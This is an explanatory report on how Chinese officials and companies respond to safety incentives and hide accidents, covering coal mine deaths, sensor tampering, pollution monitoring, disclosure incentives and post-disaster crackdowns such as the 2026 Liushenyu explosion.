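Hidden deaths probably make the effect of connections look smaller than it is, since connected companies can hide accidents more easily. The gap in death rates between connected and unconnected companies was narrowest in coal mining, where hidden deaths are a particular concern. Such data depend heavily on reporting. When stricter disclosure rules took effect in 2008, the share of companies reporting at least one death rose to eight times the previous year's.

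### When is a powerful firm worth inspecting?

Fisman and Wang use a model to explain how promotion rules could weaken this protection. Let p be the chance that a firm which skimps on safety has a fatal accident in a given period, and D the damage the accident does to the inspector's career. Over two periods, the chance of at least one fatal accident is 1 − (1 − p)², which equals p(2 − p). The inspector's expected loss from ignoring the firm is therefore p(2 − p)D. If inspecting the firm is a greater burden than that, the inspector leaves it alone.

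Suppose, with invented numbers, that p is 10% and the career damage D is 100, so the expected loss is 19. The burden on the inspector of checking an ordinary firm is 5, so an inspection is sometimes worthwhile and the firm has to allow for one. For a connected firm the burden is 25, because an inspection might offend someone powerful, so the inspector never goes and the firm can always skimp. If a new promotion rule doubles the career damage to 200, the expected loss rises to 38 and the connected firm becomes worth inspecting too.

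The model predicts that promotion rules will help most at connected companies, and the data fit this prediction. In provinces that adopted "no safety, no promotion" rules between 2008 and 2013, the death rate after adoption was 86% lower at connected companies and 30% lower at unconnected ones. Deaths were falling nationwide in those years, which may account for much of the 30%. After statistical adjustments, the extra danger of working for a connected company almost disappeared once a province had such a rule.

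These results are promising but uncertain. Provinces chose whether to adopt the rules, and those that depended heavily on coal were more likely to do so. Fisman and Wang found similar results after controlling for coal output and for differences between provinces over time. A harder problem is that the rules give inspectors a reason to hide deaths as well as prevent them, so some of the 86% may be concealment.

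Connected companies also seem to have used their connections to avoid pollution fines. Before the rules, connected and unconnected companies faced similar rates of these fines. Afterwards, the rate for connected companies was about 15 percentage points lower. Fisman and Wang suspect that these companies began using their connections less to neglect safety and more to pollute, which the safety targets did not cover. This shift would explain why connected companies remained more profitable, which the simple model did not predict. However, the estimated difference in fines becomes statistically uncertain when they compare each company only with itself.

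### What happens when local governments gain control of mines?

Jia and Nie (2017), in *Decentralization, Collusion, and Coal Mine Deaths*, used changes in who controlled the coal industry to study collusion between regulators and mines. They argue that collusion is easier when local governments are in charge, because the officials who regulate a mine are then close to its managers and its revenue. Local officials can let a mine use a dangerous method that produces more coal at lower cost, and share the gain with the mine.

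China decentralised control of its coal mines in 1998 and recentralised it a few years later. Jia and Nie's working paper *Decentralization, Collusion and Coalmine Deaths* (2011) uses data from 1995 to 2005 to compare provincial death rates in the decentralised years, 1998 to 2000, with those in the centralised years before and after. The published study found that decentralisation was associated with higher death rates. Their theory also implies that the effect should be larger where officials and firms can collude more easily, and that media exposure should reduce deaths.

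The return to central control makes this evidence more convincing than a before-and-after comparison. A steady trend, such as better machinery, would not make mines more dangerous for three years and then safer again. But three years is a short period, and much else changed during it. The government abolished the coal ministry in 1998 and set up a new coal mine safety administration in 1999. These changes could have affected both how many miners died and how completely officials counted the deaths.

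Jia and Nie's result complicates the simple case for local incentives. Giving local officials more responsibility for safety seems to help when their careers depend on it, but giving them more control over the mines seems to make collusion easier. The "no safety, no promotion" rules gave officials more responsibility without more ownership or revenue, which may be part of why deaths fell.

### Clean water above the monitor

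Some of the clearest evidence on how officials respond to measurement comes from river pollution. A water monitoring station detects pollution from factories upstream but not downstream. If officials care more about the station's readings than about how clean the river is, we would expect them to be stricter with factories just upstream than with those just downstream.

*Watering Down Environmental Regulation in China*, by He, Wang and Zhang, found that polluting firms immediately upstream of a station emitted at least 57% less organic pollution than those immediately downstream. The upstream firms also got at least 24% less output from the same labour and capital. They had spent heavily on cleaning equipment and changes to their production, which reduced pollution without adding to output.

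The study compares firms just upstream and just downstream of a station, where the river, the local economy and the weather are nearly the same. The comparison would be misleading if the government had placed stations just below unusually clean factories, or if dirty factories had moved downstream to escape inspection. Tests for both led He and colleagues to conclude that neither explains the gap. The government had chosen most sites in the 1990s for scientific reasons, such as the depth and speed of the water, before the readings affected anyone's career.

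The timing also suggests that promotion incentives caused the gap, which appeared only after 2003, when the central government began to link water readings to promotion. The gap came mainly from cities whose leaders still had a chance of promotion, and it was absent in industries that do not pollute. Strict enforcement reached only a few kilometres upstream of a station, because pollution from farther away disperses before it arrives. Upstream firms paid more in pollution fees than downstream firms, although they emitted less.

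False reporting can't easily explain these results. Lying about emissions would make a factory look cleaner but wouldn't make it less productive, so the upstream firms evidently did clean up. Some officials probably manipulated the readings as well, since the gap was larger at stations with automatic monitors, which are harder to tamper with.

China's measured water quality improved by an average of more than 0.6 of a grade on a six-grade scale between 2002 and 2007, and industrial emissions of organic pollution began to fall nationally after 2003. So the targets did more than move pollution around. But people living just downstream of a monitoring station benefited much less than those just upstream, which officials could not have known from the readings alone.

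### Hazards that nobody counts

Officials improve what their superiors measure, which makes people safer only to the extent that the measure reflects the danger. Deaths in large coal mine accidents are a fairly good measure because they are hard to hide and closely related to how dangerous the mines are. Deaths in small accidents are less reliable because managers can hide them more easily. A limit on sudden deaths gives officials no reason to protect miners from black lung, which kills slowly.

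Bad measures can also lead a government to promote the wrong people. *The Limits of Meritocracy* (Suárez Serrato, Wang and Zhang, 2016) studies how China promoted mayors who had to enforce the One Child Policy. Mayors who reported better results were more likely to be promoted, but better performance did not predict promotion when it was assessed with a measure the mayors could not manipulate. The mayors' superiors seem to have intended to reward ability but underestimated how hard it was to verify the reports. A government that makes the same mistake with safety may fill its higher ranks with officials who are good at making safety figures look good.

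Checking the figures more carefully would help with false reports, but rare disasters are a harder problem. Suppose a chemical warehouse has a one in 1,000 chance each year of exploding and killing 200 people. It would kill an average of 0.2 people a year. An official who ignores it for a five-year term has a 99.5% chance of seeing no explosion, so moving the warehouse would almost certainly leave the official's death count unchanged. The official would be more likely to meet a safety target by spending the money on preventing common accidents that kill one or two people at a time.

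The 2018 rule that keeps officials liable for gross neglect after they leave office gives them some reason to care about the warehouse. A target for removing known hazards would too, if inspectors looked for the right hazards. Safety tests for AI models also have to look for the right hazards. In an interview with the American Economic Association, Fisman advised governments to put themselves in the position of the person who faces the incentive. They should expect a safety inspector to both make workplaces safer and manipulate the numbers.

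## How are accidents and hazards hidden, and what exposes them?

Companies and officials in China hide hazards, accidents, death tolls and embarrassing findings. A mine owner who hides a death usually wants to keep producing, and a local official who helps is protecting a career or has taken a bribe. Most known concealment is local, so it deceives the central government as well as the public. Relatives, journalists, informers and outside inspectors have exposed many of the known cases. Automatic sensors now help too, although mine operators have learned to defeat them.

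### Four kinds of concealment

| What someone hides | Who gains | Whom it deceives |
|---|---|---|
| A hazard, such as gas in a mine | Owners who avoid a shutdown, and testing firms that sell false certificates | Inspectors, and the workers in danger |
| An accident | Owners, and local officials with safety targets to meet | Higher levels of government, including Beijing, and sometimes rescuers |
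| The death toll or another damaging detail | Managers and local officials who would face a more serious inquiry or a penalty | Higher levels of government and the public |
| Findings that the authorities already have | Whichever level of government they would embarrass, including Beijing | The public |

China's central government wants to know about hazards and accidents, and it punishes local officials who hide them. But once it has the facts, it can have an interest in keeping them from the public. In 2008, local officials delayed telling their superiors that baby formula was contaminated with melamine. In the case of the 2022 China Eastern plane crash, the central authorities themselves have not published the findings.

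### The Shanxi iron mines

On 9 October 2026 a court in Shanxi province sentenced 41 people over accidents at Jingcheng Mining's iron mines in Dai county. The mines had 48 accidents between 2006 and 2022, which killed 54 people, according to China National Radio's *41 Defendants Sentenced in the Jingcheng Mining Case* (2026). Two investors, Pan Dangren and Wang Sudong, ran separate parts of the site under one licence. They hired teams without mining qualifications, and these teams passed the work on to unqualified individuals, according to China Daily's *41 sentenced over fatal mine accidents* (2026).

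The accidents killed little more than one person each on average, so nearly all were small enough for the county to investigate. A company that keeps one county's officials silent can hide a long series of such deaths. Caixin's *48 Mining Accidents in 16 Years Killed 54 People* (2026) reports that Pan gave officials bribes of money and goods worth 8.6 million yuan and Wang gave them 2.7 million, partly to hide accidents.

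Sixth Tone's *After Exposé, Chinese Firm Under Lens for Hiding Mining Deaths* summarises an investigation by China Newsweek, a state-owned magazine, which found that the company had also paid families to settle several deaths privately so that the mines could keep running. When a worker died in August 2022, the family received more than usual because deaths at the site had already passed a certain number. In 2014 the company told the local government that a landslide had trapped one person, when it had killed four.

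Jingcheng reportedly hid seven deaths in 2018 alone. That equals about 1% of the 653 work accident deaths Shanxi reported for 2022, so a few dozen companies hiding as many could seriously distort the province's figures.

In June 2023, China Newsweek reported at least 17 hidden deaths. A month later, provincial investigators put the number at 43. *Unreported deaths lead to 28 arrests* (Li, 2023) reports that they had arrested 28 people and were investigating 16 government workers. If the 54 deaths in the verdict include these 43, the company hid about four in five of them.

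The court convicted only seven of the 41 defendants of failing to report an accident, in cases where their silence had delayed a rescue. Pan received seven years, the maximum, for the fatal accidents and 11 for bribery, which the court combined into a 16-year sentence.

### A false time in Huize

In Huize county, Yunnan province, two officials hid the time of an accident that was already widely known. At about 2:30 in the morning on 31 May 2026, a slope collapsed on people illegally digging phosphate. A second collapse buried three people who were trying to rescue them. Five people died, and a half-buried survivor called the police at 2:58.

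The heads of the county's emergency management and natural resources departments agreed to report that the accident had happened at 4:30. County leaders passed the false time on to their superiors, according to China National Radio's *Illegal Phosphate Mining Leaves Five Dead and One Injured* (2026). By 4:30, police, ambulances and firefighters had been at the site for about an hour and had already freed the survivor.

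The false time reached Xinhua, the national news agency, the same day. Beijing News's *Illegal Mining Collapse in Huize, Yunnan, Kills Five* (2026) carried a Xinhua dispatch that put the accident at 4:30. The time was most likely falsified because accidents must be reported to the city within two hours, and a later accident time makes a late report look punctual.

The city ran the inquiry instead of the county because five people had died, and the police record of the call contradicted the county's story. China Daily's *Two officials falsified time of Huize mine accident* (2026) reported that investigators also found a deputy township head had led 18 inspections that year without noticing any illegal mining. Xinhua's summary of the findings left out the false time and repeated the investigators' view that the emergency response had been timely and efficient. But state television and China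 Daily reported the falsification, so the authorities evidently did not try to suppress it.

### Blinded sensors in Liupanshui

In Liupanshui, a coal-mining city in Guizhou province, mines hid hazards that had not yet hurt anyone. On the evening of 9 May 2026, a sensor at the Yangjiazhai coal mine measured 1.75% methane, above the limit of 1%. Four sensors covered the area, but only this one raised the alarm, according to China Central Television's *Gas Probes Blinded, False Reports Invented* (2026). On the instructions of the manager on duty, workers had moved the other three, putting one under the outlet of a compressed-air pipe so that it measured clean air. Staff then disconnected the sensor that had raised the alarm.

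The Guizhou office of the National Mine Safety Administration found remotely that a methane sensor in a mine was in the wrong place. Methane normally clears slowly, but the sensor's readings had dropped straight to zero, and video showed its location. Two local inspectors assigned to the mine missed the problem, although the same data appeared on a large screen in its duty room.

An official from the Guizhou office explained that without the tampering, the mine would have had to stop work and evacuate. The authorities fined the mine 1.65 million yuan and closed it for five days. Two people went to prison, one for seven months and the other for six.

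Another mine in the same district had done much the same in 2024. After part of a tunnel roof fell and gas levels became unstable, workers moved the methane and carbon monoxide sensors and covered the cameras. Four days later, the mine's manager had a welder with an expired certificate cut up rails there with a torch. The gas caught fire, endangering 15 people. *Sensors Moved, Surveillance Cameras Covered* (Sun, 2026) reports that the manager and a deputy each received six months in prison.

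From 2021 to 2023, a testing firm in the city faked safety checks on gas detectors and other instruments, issuing more than 10,000 false reports to 37 of the city's 101 working coal mines. The firm had no licence, so it used another company's name and forged that company's seals. Inspectors discovered the fraud after a gas incident in May 2023, when a detector that had just passed its test showed a high methane reading above ground. A court convicted those responsible of contract fraud, among other crimes, which suggests that at least some of the mines were victims. Managers who trusted the reports could have unknowingly sent people underground with broken detectors.

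### The leak nobody could see

A state-owned vaccine plant in the city of Lanzhou exposed more than 10,000 people to bacteria in 2019, and months passed before anyone noticed. The plant made animal vaccines against brucellosis, a disease that people usually catch from livestock and that can become chronic. In July and August it used expired disinfectant, which left live *Brucella* bacteria in its waste gas. The wind carried the bacteria to a veterinary research institute and the surrounding neighbourhood.

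The first two positive tests came on 28 November, from students at the institute. *A systematic analysis of and recommendations for public health events involving brucellosis* reports that 181 people there had tested positive by 25 December, only one of whom had symptoms. Thirteen people from a province in the far northeast who had worked at the institute in August also tested positive, which helped date the leak. By November 2020, 10,528 residents had antibodies, which show exposure but not necessarily illness. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* calls this the largest and longest recorded outbreak to originate in a laboratory.

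The plant's managers could have known that the disinfectant was out of date, but they may not have known that bacteria were escaping. Penalties for concealment don't help when nobody has noticed a leak, and the same problem may arise with AI incidents. Lanzhou was fortunate that the wind blew toward an institute of animal disease researchers. Elsewhere, doctors might have taken much longer to connect scattered fevers and joint pain with a vaccine plant.

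After the discovery, the authorities still did not publish details of the patients' condition or say which of the plant's two vaccines had caused the infections. More than 3,200 people had signed compensation agreements by then.

Such leaks are not unique to China. *What risk do Brucella vaccines pose to humans?* describes an outbreak at a Spanish vaccine factory, reported in 1987, in which a ventilation failure infected workers. China has also handled a similar case more openly. *Outbreak of occupational Brucella infection caused by live attenuated Brucella vaccine* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2022) describes how the disease control centre in Chongqing learned in December 2020 that 15 employees of a company there had tested positive. The centre's staff investigated with the local health department and published the results in an international journal. That outbreak was much smaller, however,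 so disclosing it was less embarrassing.

### When does harsher punishment backfire?

Harsher punishment for accidents gives an owner more reason both to prevent them and to hide them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reporting a death costs a mine owner 10 million yuan, mostly in lost production. Hiding it costs 2 million in hush money and bribes. If the death is discovered, the owner also pays the original 10 million plus a 5 million penalty for concealment. With a 20% chance of discovery, the expected cost of hiding the death is 2 + 0.2 × 15 = 5 million yuan, half the cost of reporting it.

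The table shows how different policies change the comparison. Costs are in millions of yuan.

| Policy | Cost of reporting | Chance of exposure | Cost if exposed | Expected cost of hiding | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 20% | 15 | 5 | Hide |
| Accident penalty rises by 10 | 20 | 20% | 25 | 7 | Hide |
| Concealment penalty rises from 5 to 45 | 10 | 20% | 55 | 13 | Report |
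| Chance of exposure rises to 60% | 10 | 60% | 15 | 11 | Report |
| Owners who report pay only 4 | 4 | 20% | 15 | 5 | Report |

If the government raises the accident penalty, an honest owner always pays the increase, but an owner who hides the death pays it only one time in five. The advantage of hiding therefore grows from 5 million to 13 million. The higher penalty also does little to prevent accidents. It doubles the cost of an accident for an honest owner, but raises the expected cost for an owner who hides accidents only from 5 million to 7 million.

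Harsher punishment does not increase concealment if exposure is almost certain, as it is after an explosion that kills dozens of people. It can reduce concealment if the extra penalty is for hiding the accident rather than for the accident itself. Leniency toward people who report also helps. One example is the 2018 exemption for local leaders who carried out their safety duties, but it encourages honesty only if leaders trust their superiors to apply it after a bad accident.

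A shutdown can cost a company far more than the fines for an accident. In May 2026, a roof fall killed one worker at the Baizhu phosphate mine in Hubei province. *Roof Fall at Phosphate Mine Kills One and Injures One* (Xu, 2026) reports that the mine's parent company extended the stoppage to October and expected it to cost about 45 million yuan in profit. The maximum fine on a firm for an accident of this size is normally one million yuan. Local safety officials knew about the death, but the company did not tell investors until August.

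An imaginary owner who faces the same losses could hide the death for 2 million yuan, while reporting it would cost about 46 million. Exposure would add about 51 million, including the maximum fine of 5 million for concealment. Hiding the death would therefore be cheaper on average unless the chance of exposure was above 86%. This comparison leaves out prison and other personal penalties, which may matter more to an owner than the money, but it suggests that fines alone are far too low to make reporting the cheaper choice at a profitable mine.

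Each hidden death also makes the next one harder to report. If Jingcheng had reported a death in 2018, investigators might have asked about earlier ones. An owner with ten hidden deaths has more to lose from an inquiry than an owner with none, so a penalty that grows with the number of hidden deaths may keep the owner silent. A temporary amnesty would avoid this, but it would let people escape punishment for deaths they had covered up.

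China can also punish people for a hazard before it kills anyone. Prosecutors in both Liupanshui tampering cases used the crime of dangerous operation, which requires a real danger of serious harm but no deaths. Hiding deaths therefore does not protect managers from this charge, but the charge gives them more reason to hide the hazard itself.

### Families, journalists and informers

An accident is easier to hide when fewer people know about it. If each person who knows about a death has an independent 5% chance of talking, the chance that at least one talks is 64% with 20 people and 23% with five. This helps explain why deaths in small accidents are the easiest to hide. The chances are not actually independent, though, because a company can pay or threaten a whole crew.

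Relatives are especially hard to keep quiet, since they know that someone has died. At Jingcheng, the son of a miner buried in the 2014 landslide alerted the police so they could attempt a rescue. In September 2022 another landslide killed three drivers, and the company tried to hide that too, but failed because one driver's relatives were unhappy with the negotiations and reported the case. But many families accepted the company's money, and the investigations of 2014 and 2022 did not uncover the full series of deaths.

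It took a magazine, China Newsweek, to expose the deaths. Journalists can connect deaths when each family knows only about its own, and publication puts pressure on officials above the county. The city government announced an investigation one day after the article was published. But the magazine is state-owned, and it was exposing a private company and local officials, so this case is weak evidence about whether journalists could expose something that Beijing wanted to hide.

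Employees can also report accidents anonymously. On 23 July 2023 a roof fall at a gold mine in Henan province killed one worker, and the company kept the accident secret. Two months later the city's safety committee ordered the district government to check a tip-off, which turned out to be true, according to the Shanzhou District investigation team's *Investigation Report on the "7·23" Roof Fall at the Shenjiayao Gold Mine* (2023).

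Some local governments now encourage such reports. In an October 2023 notice, the work safety committee in Huainan, a coal city in Anhui province, told mines to display reward notices at their pitheads. It also told the police, health, civil affairs and other departments to share information about hidden accidents. This sharing makes a death harder to hide, because a company would have to keep it out of hospital and funeral home records as well as the safety department's.

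Shanxi's whistleblower rules of June 2026, issued less than three weeks after the Liushenyu explosion, specifically encourage miners and the parents, spouses and children of the dead to come forward. A reward makes silence more expensive to buy, since a company has to offer every witness more than the reward. But local authorities generally handle the tips, and an informer who gives a real name must also provide an ID number. Someone who suspects that county officials are taking bribes may not want to give them that information. Informers can also go to the national mine safety regulator's offices, which is safer if those offices are honest.

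Rival officials seem to be a weaker check. Liu's study suggests that they can see little of what happens inside another county's mines. They are probably more useful when they keep separate records, like the police in Huize.

### Inspectors from outside

Inspectors sent by Beijing do not depend on the local taxes and jobs that a mine provides. During the 2026 inspections, they examined an oil transport company in Shaanxi province whose records showed every tanker exactly 68.3% full for two and a half years. China National Radio's *All 91 Inspection Reports Were Fake* (2026) reported that, according to delivery slips, one tanker rated for 14 tonnes had carried 22. In Guizhou, inspectors became suspicious of safety certificates that a testing company in the coastal province of Fujian had issued for two tankers. Location data showed that one of the tankers had not been to Fujian that year, and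 the owner admitted to buying the certificates. The testing company had submitted 84 such reports, none of them based on a real inspection.

Some statistical evidence suggests that the independence of safety inspectors matters. *Government–Firm Collusion and Mining Disasters* (Nie and Jiang, 2011) studies large state-owned coal mines from 1995 to 2005. It assumes that collusion was more likely if the vice-governor in charge of safety was a local, was over 50 on taking the post or was in a fifth year in office. Death rates were higher under vice-governors with these traits from 1998 to 2002, when provinces managed the mines. The traits made no significant difference before 1998, when the central government managed the mines, or from 2003 to 2005, after the government had separated safety inspectors from local governments and coal production. The later period lasted only three years, so the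 study could have missed a smaller effect.

Central inspectors don't depend on the county for their salaries, but they can still be corrupt and take mine owners' money. A month after the Liushenyu explosion, anti-corruption authorities announced that they were investigating Geng Qinglu, an official in the Shanxi office of the National Mine Safety Administration, for suspected serious violations of the law connected with the disaster, Xinhua reported. By July, the head, a deputy head and the chief engineer of one bureau were all under investigation, according to China News Service.

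### Automatic monitors

The best evidence that technology can expose false reports comes from air pollution. Local environmental bureaus used to collect readings and send them to Beijing, so they could leave out bad hours or report lower numbers. Starting in 2012, the central government connected monitoring stations to a network that sent readings directly to Beijing and the public in real time. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) used the switch to measure how much pollution the bureaus had hidden.

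The study compared readings from 654 stations in 123 cities just before and just after each city's switch. The equipment that measured PM10, particles up to 10 micrometres wide, stayed the same, but reported PM10 immediately rose by about 35 micrograms per cubic metre, or 35% of the average level after the switch. The earlier reports had therefore left out roughly a third of the pollution.

The jump in reported pollution remained after Greenstone and colleagues adjusted for season and weather. The adjustment for season was needed because many cities switched in January, when pollution in China is usually high. Satellite measurements of particles in the air showed no jump. Reported levels also stayed about 24% to 32% higher over the following year than in similar places that had not yet switched. Readings for two other pollutants, which rarely affected a city's official air quality score,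 changed much less. This suggests officials had mainly falsified the numbers that affected their careers.

Greenstone and colleagues could test 74 cities individually, and 33 showed clear underreporting. Underreporting was more common in poorer and more polluted cities, but not clearly more common in corrupt ones. The public had also been acting on the false figures. Online searches for anti-smog masks roughly tripled after the switch, although publicity around the new system may explain part of the increase.

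Sending readings directly to Beijing stops officials from altering them on the way, but officials can still change the air that the sensor measures. In 2016, environmental officials in Xi'an blocked the inlet of an automatic monitor with cotton yarn. InforMEA, a United Nations database of environmental law, summarises the case, which China's Supreme People's Court later made a model for other courts. The compressed-air pipe in Liupanshui also changed the air that the sensor measured.

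Tampering is easier to catch when several independent measurements should agree. The air network automatically flags a station whose readings don't match those of its neighbours, and the Yangjiazhai mine was caught because one of its four sensors still worked. The tanker company in Shaanxi escaped this kind of check for years because the province's electronic system stored the weights the company typed in but wasn't connected to the scales where the tankers loaded. Some other parts of China now require loading sites to connect their scales, so the system can automatically compare the typed weight with the measured one.

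## What do crackdowns achieve?

Crackdowns in China can stop dangerous production within days and put senior officials under investigation within weeks. The effect often lasts when the government permanently closes firms, but stricter inspection tends to fade, especially when the goods those firms produced run short.

Campaign-style enforcement is a short, intense drive of inspections, closures and punishments, which higher authorities usually order after a disaster. Mines and chemical plants are the typical targets, but Chinese regulators have also used campaigns against falsified drug trials, unsafe high-speed trains and the misuse of AI.

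### Why not inspect properly all year?

Routine inspection needs skilled inspectors who are willing to act against firms that their own local government relies on, and China has too few of them. A campaign makes up for this shortage for a few weeks. Once the country's top leader has demanded action, a county official runs a greater risk by protecting a mine than by closing it, and central teams bring in inspectors from outside. Both effects end when the teams go home and the leader turns to other matters.

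In *Clean Air at What Cost?* (2023), the political scientist Denise van der Kamp uses case studies and quantitative evidence to examine the harshest kind of pollution crackdown, which the book calls "blunt force" regulation. The government shuts or demolishes polluting factories en masse instead of making each one meet the standard. Van der Kamp argues that this apparent show of strength is a sign of weak control over the bureaucracy, because the shutdowns are meant more to scare local officials into obeying the central government than to scare polluters into obeying the law.

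A closure is also much easier to check than compliance. The central government needs an honest inspector on site to know whether a factory runs its filters every night, but almost anyone can see whether the factory is shut. However, careful firms may close along with careless ones, which gives a firm less reason to be careful. Van der Kamp finds that air quality improved in almost all Chinese cities, but with immense social and economic harm.

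### The Liushenyu explosion, stage by stage

The response to the Liushenyu coal mine explosion of May 2026 followed the usual sequence, although many mines closed before the central inspectors set out.

| Stage | What happened in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Disaster | 22 May: gas explodes underground, killing at least 82 people |
| Orders from the top | By 27 May: Xi Jinping has issued instructions, and a State Council team has begun its inquiry |
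| Closures | Late May and June: more than 100 mines in Shanxi stop production |
| Mass inspection | 10 June: 24 central teams start a month of unannounced checks in every province |
| Punishments | 2 June to 20 July: authorities announce investigations of county and provincial officials |
| Relaxation | Mid-September: three national agencies tell coal provinces to restart mines |

Liang (2026) reports in *Chinese safety official investigated over deadly Liushenyu Coal Mine blast* that the central government also opened hotlines for public tips about hazards, unreported accidents and corrupt regulators. One Shanxi county offered up to 2 million yuan for revealing a hidden part of a mine, according to Caixin's *In Depth* (2026).

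### Behind the false doors

At first nobody knew how many people had been in the mine. State television reported 90 deaths before officials lowered the figure to 82, according to Fortune (2026). A board at the entrance listed 124 people underground, but rescuers established that 247 had gone in. Caixin reports that 103 of them had no location card, the electronic tag that shows where a miner is.

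Many of the miners had been working in areas hidden from regulators. Xinhua's *Another Shanxi Official Investigated over Mine Disaster That Killed 82* (2026) describes two sets of drawings and two monitoring systems used to conceal some coal faces. Workers had built false doors from wire mesh and woven sacks and sprayed them with concrete to look like rock. When inspectors arrived, someone at the entrance sent a warning, and the people inside shut the door and smeared it with coal dust. Survivors told Caixin that the mine often ignored gas alarms or covered the sensors.

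A trader quoted in Caixin's *China Mine Blast Exposes Illegal Labor, Untaxed Coal Trade* (2026) estimated that the mine produced up to 3.6 million tonnes a year, three times its approved capacity. At an untaxed profit of about 300 yuan a tonne, the hidden 2.4 million tonnes would earn roughly 2 million yuan a day. The normal maximum fine on a firm for an accident of the highest grade is 20 million yuan, or ten days' profit from the hidden coal. Even the fivefold fine that the law allows in especially grave cases equals about seven weeks' profit. The estimate comes from one trader, but even if the hidden output were far smaller, the fine would still be small compared with the profit.

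Regulators had plenty of warning. They had been running a national campaign against hidden workings since 2023 and had closed 510 of them, according to Caixin. They fined Liushenyu for one in 2025 and had penalised the mine at least five times in five years. The mine was also on a 2024 national list of disaster-prone mines. Energy Connects' *China's Scrambled Weather and Safety Scrutiny Tilt Coal Higher* reported that an official notice in October 2025 singled out Shanxi for its poor safety record. Yet in January 2026 the province gave the mine the second-best of its four safety ratings. The county's Party secretary inspected the mine around then, a few months before the explosion.

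Shanxi approved the Liushenyu mine in 2009 as part of an earlier campaign to merge small mines into larger, safer ones. The merged mine was licensed and had modern monitoring, but its operators still dug illegally.

### Which officials fell?

The investigations began with county officials and later reached the provincial government. Five days after the announcement about the Party secretary, the authorities said they were investigating three county emergency management officials, including the head of the bureau, according to Global Times' *Three local emergency management officials placed under investigation* (2026). On 10 June, they announced an investigation into a deputy head of the provincial department.

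Inspectors who answer to Beijing fared worst. China News Service reported that by 20 July at least eight officials of the National Mine Safety Administration's Shanxi office were under investigation. Five came from the division that covers the area around the mine, and the notices about them mention the explosion. The other three were leaders of the office, including its director, Hu Haijun. ABC News' *China investigates mine-safety official for corruption after deadly gas explosion* (2026) calls him the province's top mine safety official. The notices about the three leaders do not mention Liushenyu, so their alleged offences may be unrelated to it.

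Investigations on this scale should frighten other officials, but they started only after 82 people had died. An official elsewhere who takes money to overlook a hidden coal face may reasonably expect that it will never explode. Regulators found the same evidence in 2025, when they fined the mine, but no comparable purge followed.

### Then coal ran short

Within days of the explosion, mines in Shanxi that could produce more than 300,000 tonnes a day had stopped for safety checks, according to Reuters' *China's June coal output falls 9.7% year-on-year after mine accident* (2026). Reuters' *China's coking coal imports set to rise* (2026) reported that by mid-June, 155 mines in the province had shut and steelmakers' suppliers were turning to Canada and Australia.

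The slowdown spread beyond those mines. From June to September, Shanxi produced 142 million tonnes less than a year earlier, according to figures in Guo (2026), *National Energy Administration: Coal Supply Is Steadily Recovering*. The drop was about 1.2 million tonnes a day, nearly four times the capacity that stopped in the first days. Sxcoal's *Follow-up* (2026) helps explain the difference by reporting that most mines were cutting output on their own initiative in late August, partly because of safety worries and partly because they had been producing too much. Some of the lost output was therefore probably coal that the mines should not have been digging, and stopping that production improved safety.

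High coal prices put pressure on the government to relax the crackdown. In late September, coal for power stations cost nearly 40% more than a year earlier, and Guo reports that the main listed companies of the five big power groups each lost more than half their third-quarter profit. Both the crackdown and high international energy prices contributed, but winter was coming and the government had more control over Shanxi's mines than over world prices.

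In mid-September the national planning, energy and mine safety agencies told coal provinces to restart mines where it was safe. By 21 October, 220 mines in Shanxi had reopened after fixing the problems inspectors found, according to Phoenix New Media's *Shanxi's September Coal Output Nears 80 Million Tonnes* (2026). Neighbouring Shaanxi went further, saying that local governments should not, in principle, stop mines during major local events. On 2 November, Shanxi's energy bureau told mines to follow the province's new safety rules strictly while raising output, Yicai reported.

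The recovery was still incomplete that autumn. National output in October was 5.8% lower than a year earlier, according to National Business Daily's *October Raw Coal Output Falls 5.8%* (2026), although Shanxi's output had risen by about 5% since September.

Earlier coal safety campaigns ended in much the same way, or barely started. In 2021, a crackdown before the Party's hundredth anniversary cut production so much that it contributed to a coal shortage and power cuts across the country, according to Energy Connects' *China Coal Mine Blast Tests Limits of Xi's Energy Security Push*. The government then called on mines to run at full capacity even if they exceeded their quotas, as Murtaugh reported in *China relaxes coal mine safety efforts on electricity crisis*. The coal death rate then jumped between 2021 and 2023. When a landslide at a mine in Inner Mongolia killed 53 people in 2023,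 China was trying to produce more coal. Officials emphasised accident prevention but did not restrict national output, and they restarted the mine to help increase it.

A set of 17 rules that Shanxi drafted in July may outlast the 2026 campaign. According to Taiyuan Daily, the draft requires officials to compare five figures for each mine: coal output, electricity use, the number of people going underground, gas released and explosives used. This could expose a mine like Liushenyu, because digging three times as much coal takes more power, people and explosives. The draft also makes safety a condition for promoting the leaders of coal counties. Officials may not keep comparing the figures in a winter when the province is short of coal.

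### Chemical plants after Tianjin and Xiangshui

China's chemical industry went through two such cycles in four years. On 12 August 2015 a hazardous chemicals warehouse exploded in the port of Tianjin. The disaster killed 165 people, 99 of them firefighters, and left eight missing. The warehouse's operator, Ruihai, had stored far more dangerous material than allowed, close to apartment blocks. One of its owners was the son of a former port police chief and held his shares in another person's name. In 2016 courts sentenced 49 people, about half of them officials.

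The most ambitious reform came in 2017, when the State Council's General Office ordered chemical plants to upgrade, move to a proper chemical park or shut down if they were too close to densely populated areas. Smaller plants and the most hazardous large ones had until 2020, and the rest until 2025. The order affected about 1,200 plants.

Moving a plant protects the people who lived near it, but not its workers or its new neighbours. On 21 March 2019 the Tianjiayi plant exploded in a chemical park in Xiangshui county, in northern Jiangsu province, and killed 78 people. Poorer counties in northern Jiangsu had taken in many chemical firms as the richer south tightened its pollution rules. National inspectors had listed 13 safety problems at the plant a year before the explosion. Tianjiayi had illegally stored chemical waste for years, and the waste heated up until it caught fire.

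This time the local government closed the entire park for good. A draft provincial plan proposed cutting the number of chemical producers in Jiangsu from more than 5,000 to fewer than 1,000 by 2022. The Party and the State Council issued new national guidelines on hazardous chemicals in 2020. The following year, "dangerous operation", the charge in the Liupanshui sensor cases, became a crime.

Large accidents continued. Four months after Xiangshui, an explosion at a gas plant in Yima, Henan province, killed 15 people, and one at a chemical plant in Panjin, in the north-east, killed 13 in January 2023. Both were much smaller than the Tianjin disaster, and a few disasters are not enough to show whether the industry's overall risk rose or fell. But the same failings recurred. At both Tianjin and Xiangshui, a company hid dangerous material, and private consultants who were supposed to assess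 its safety or environmental risks produced false reports. Closing a chemical park removes the danger there but does not prevent consultants from producing false reports elsewhere.

### How long do the effects last?

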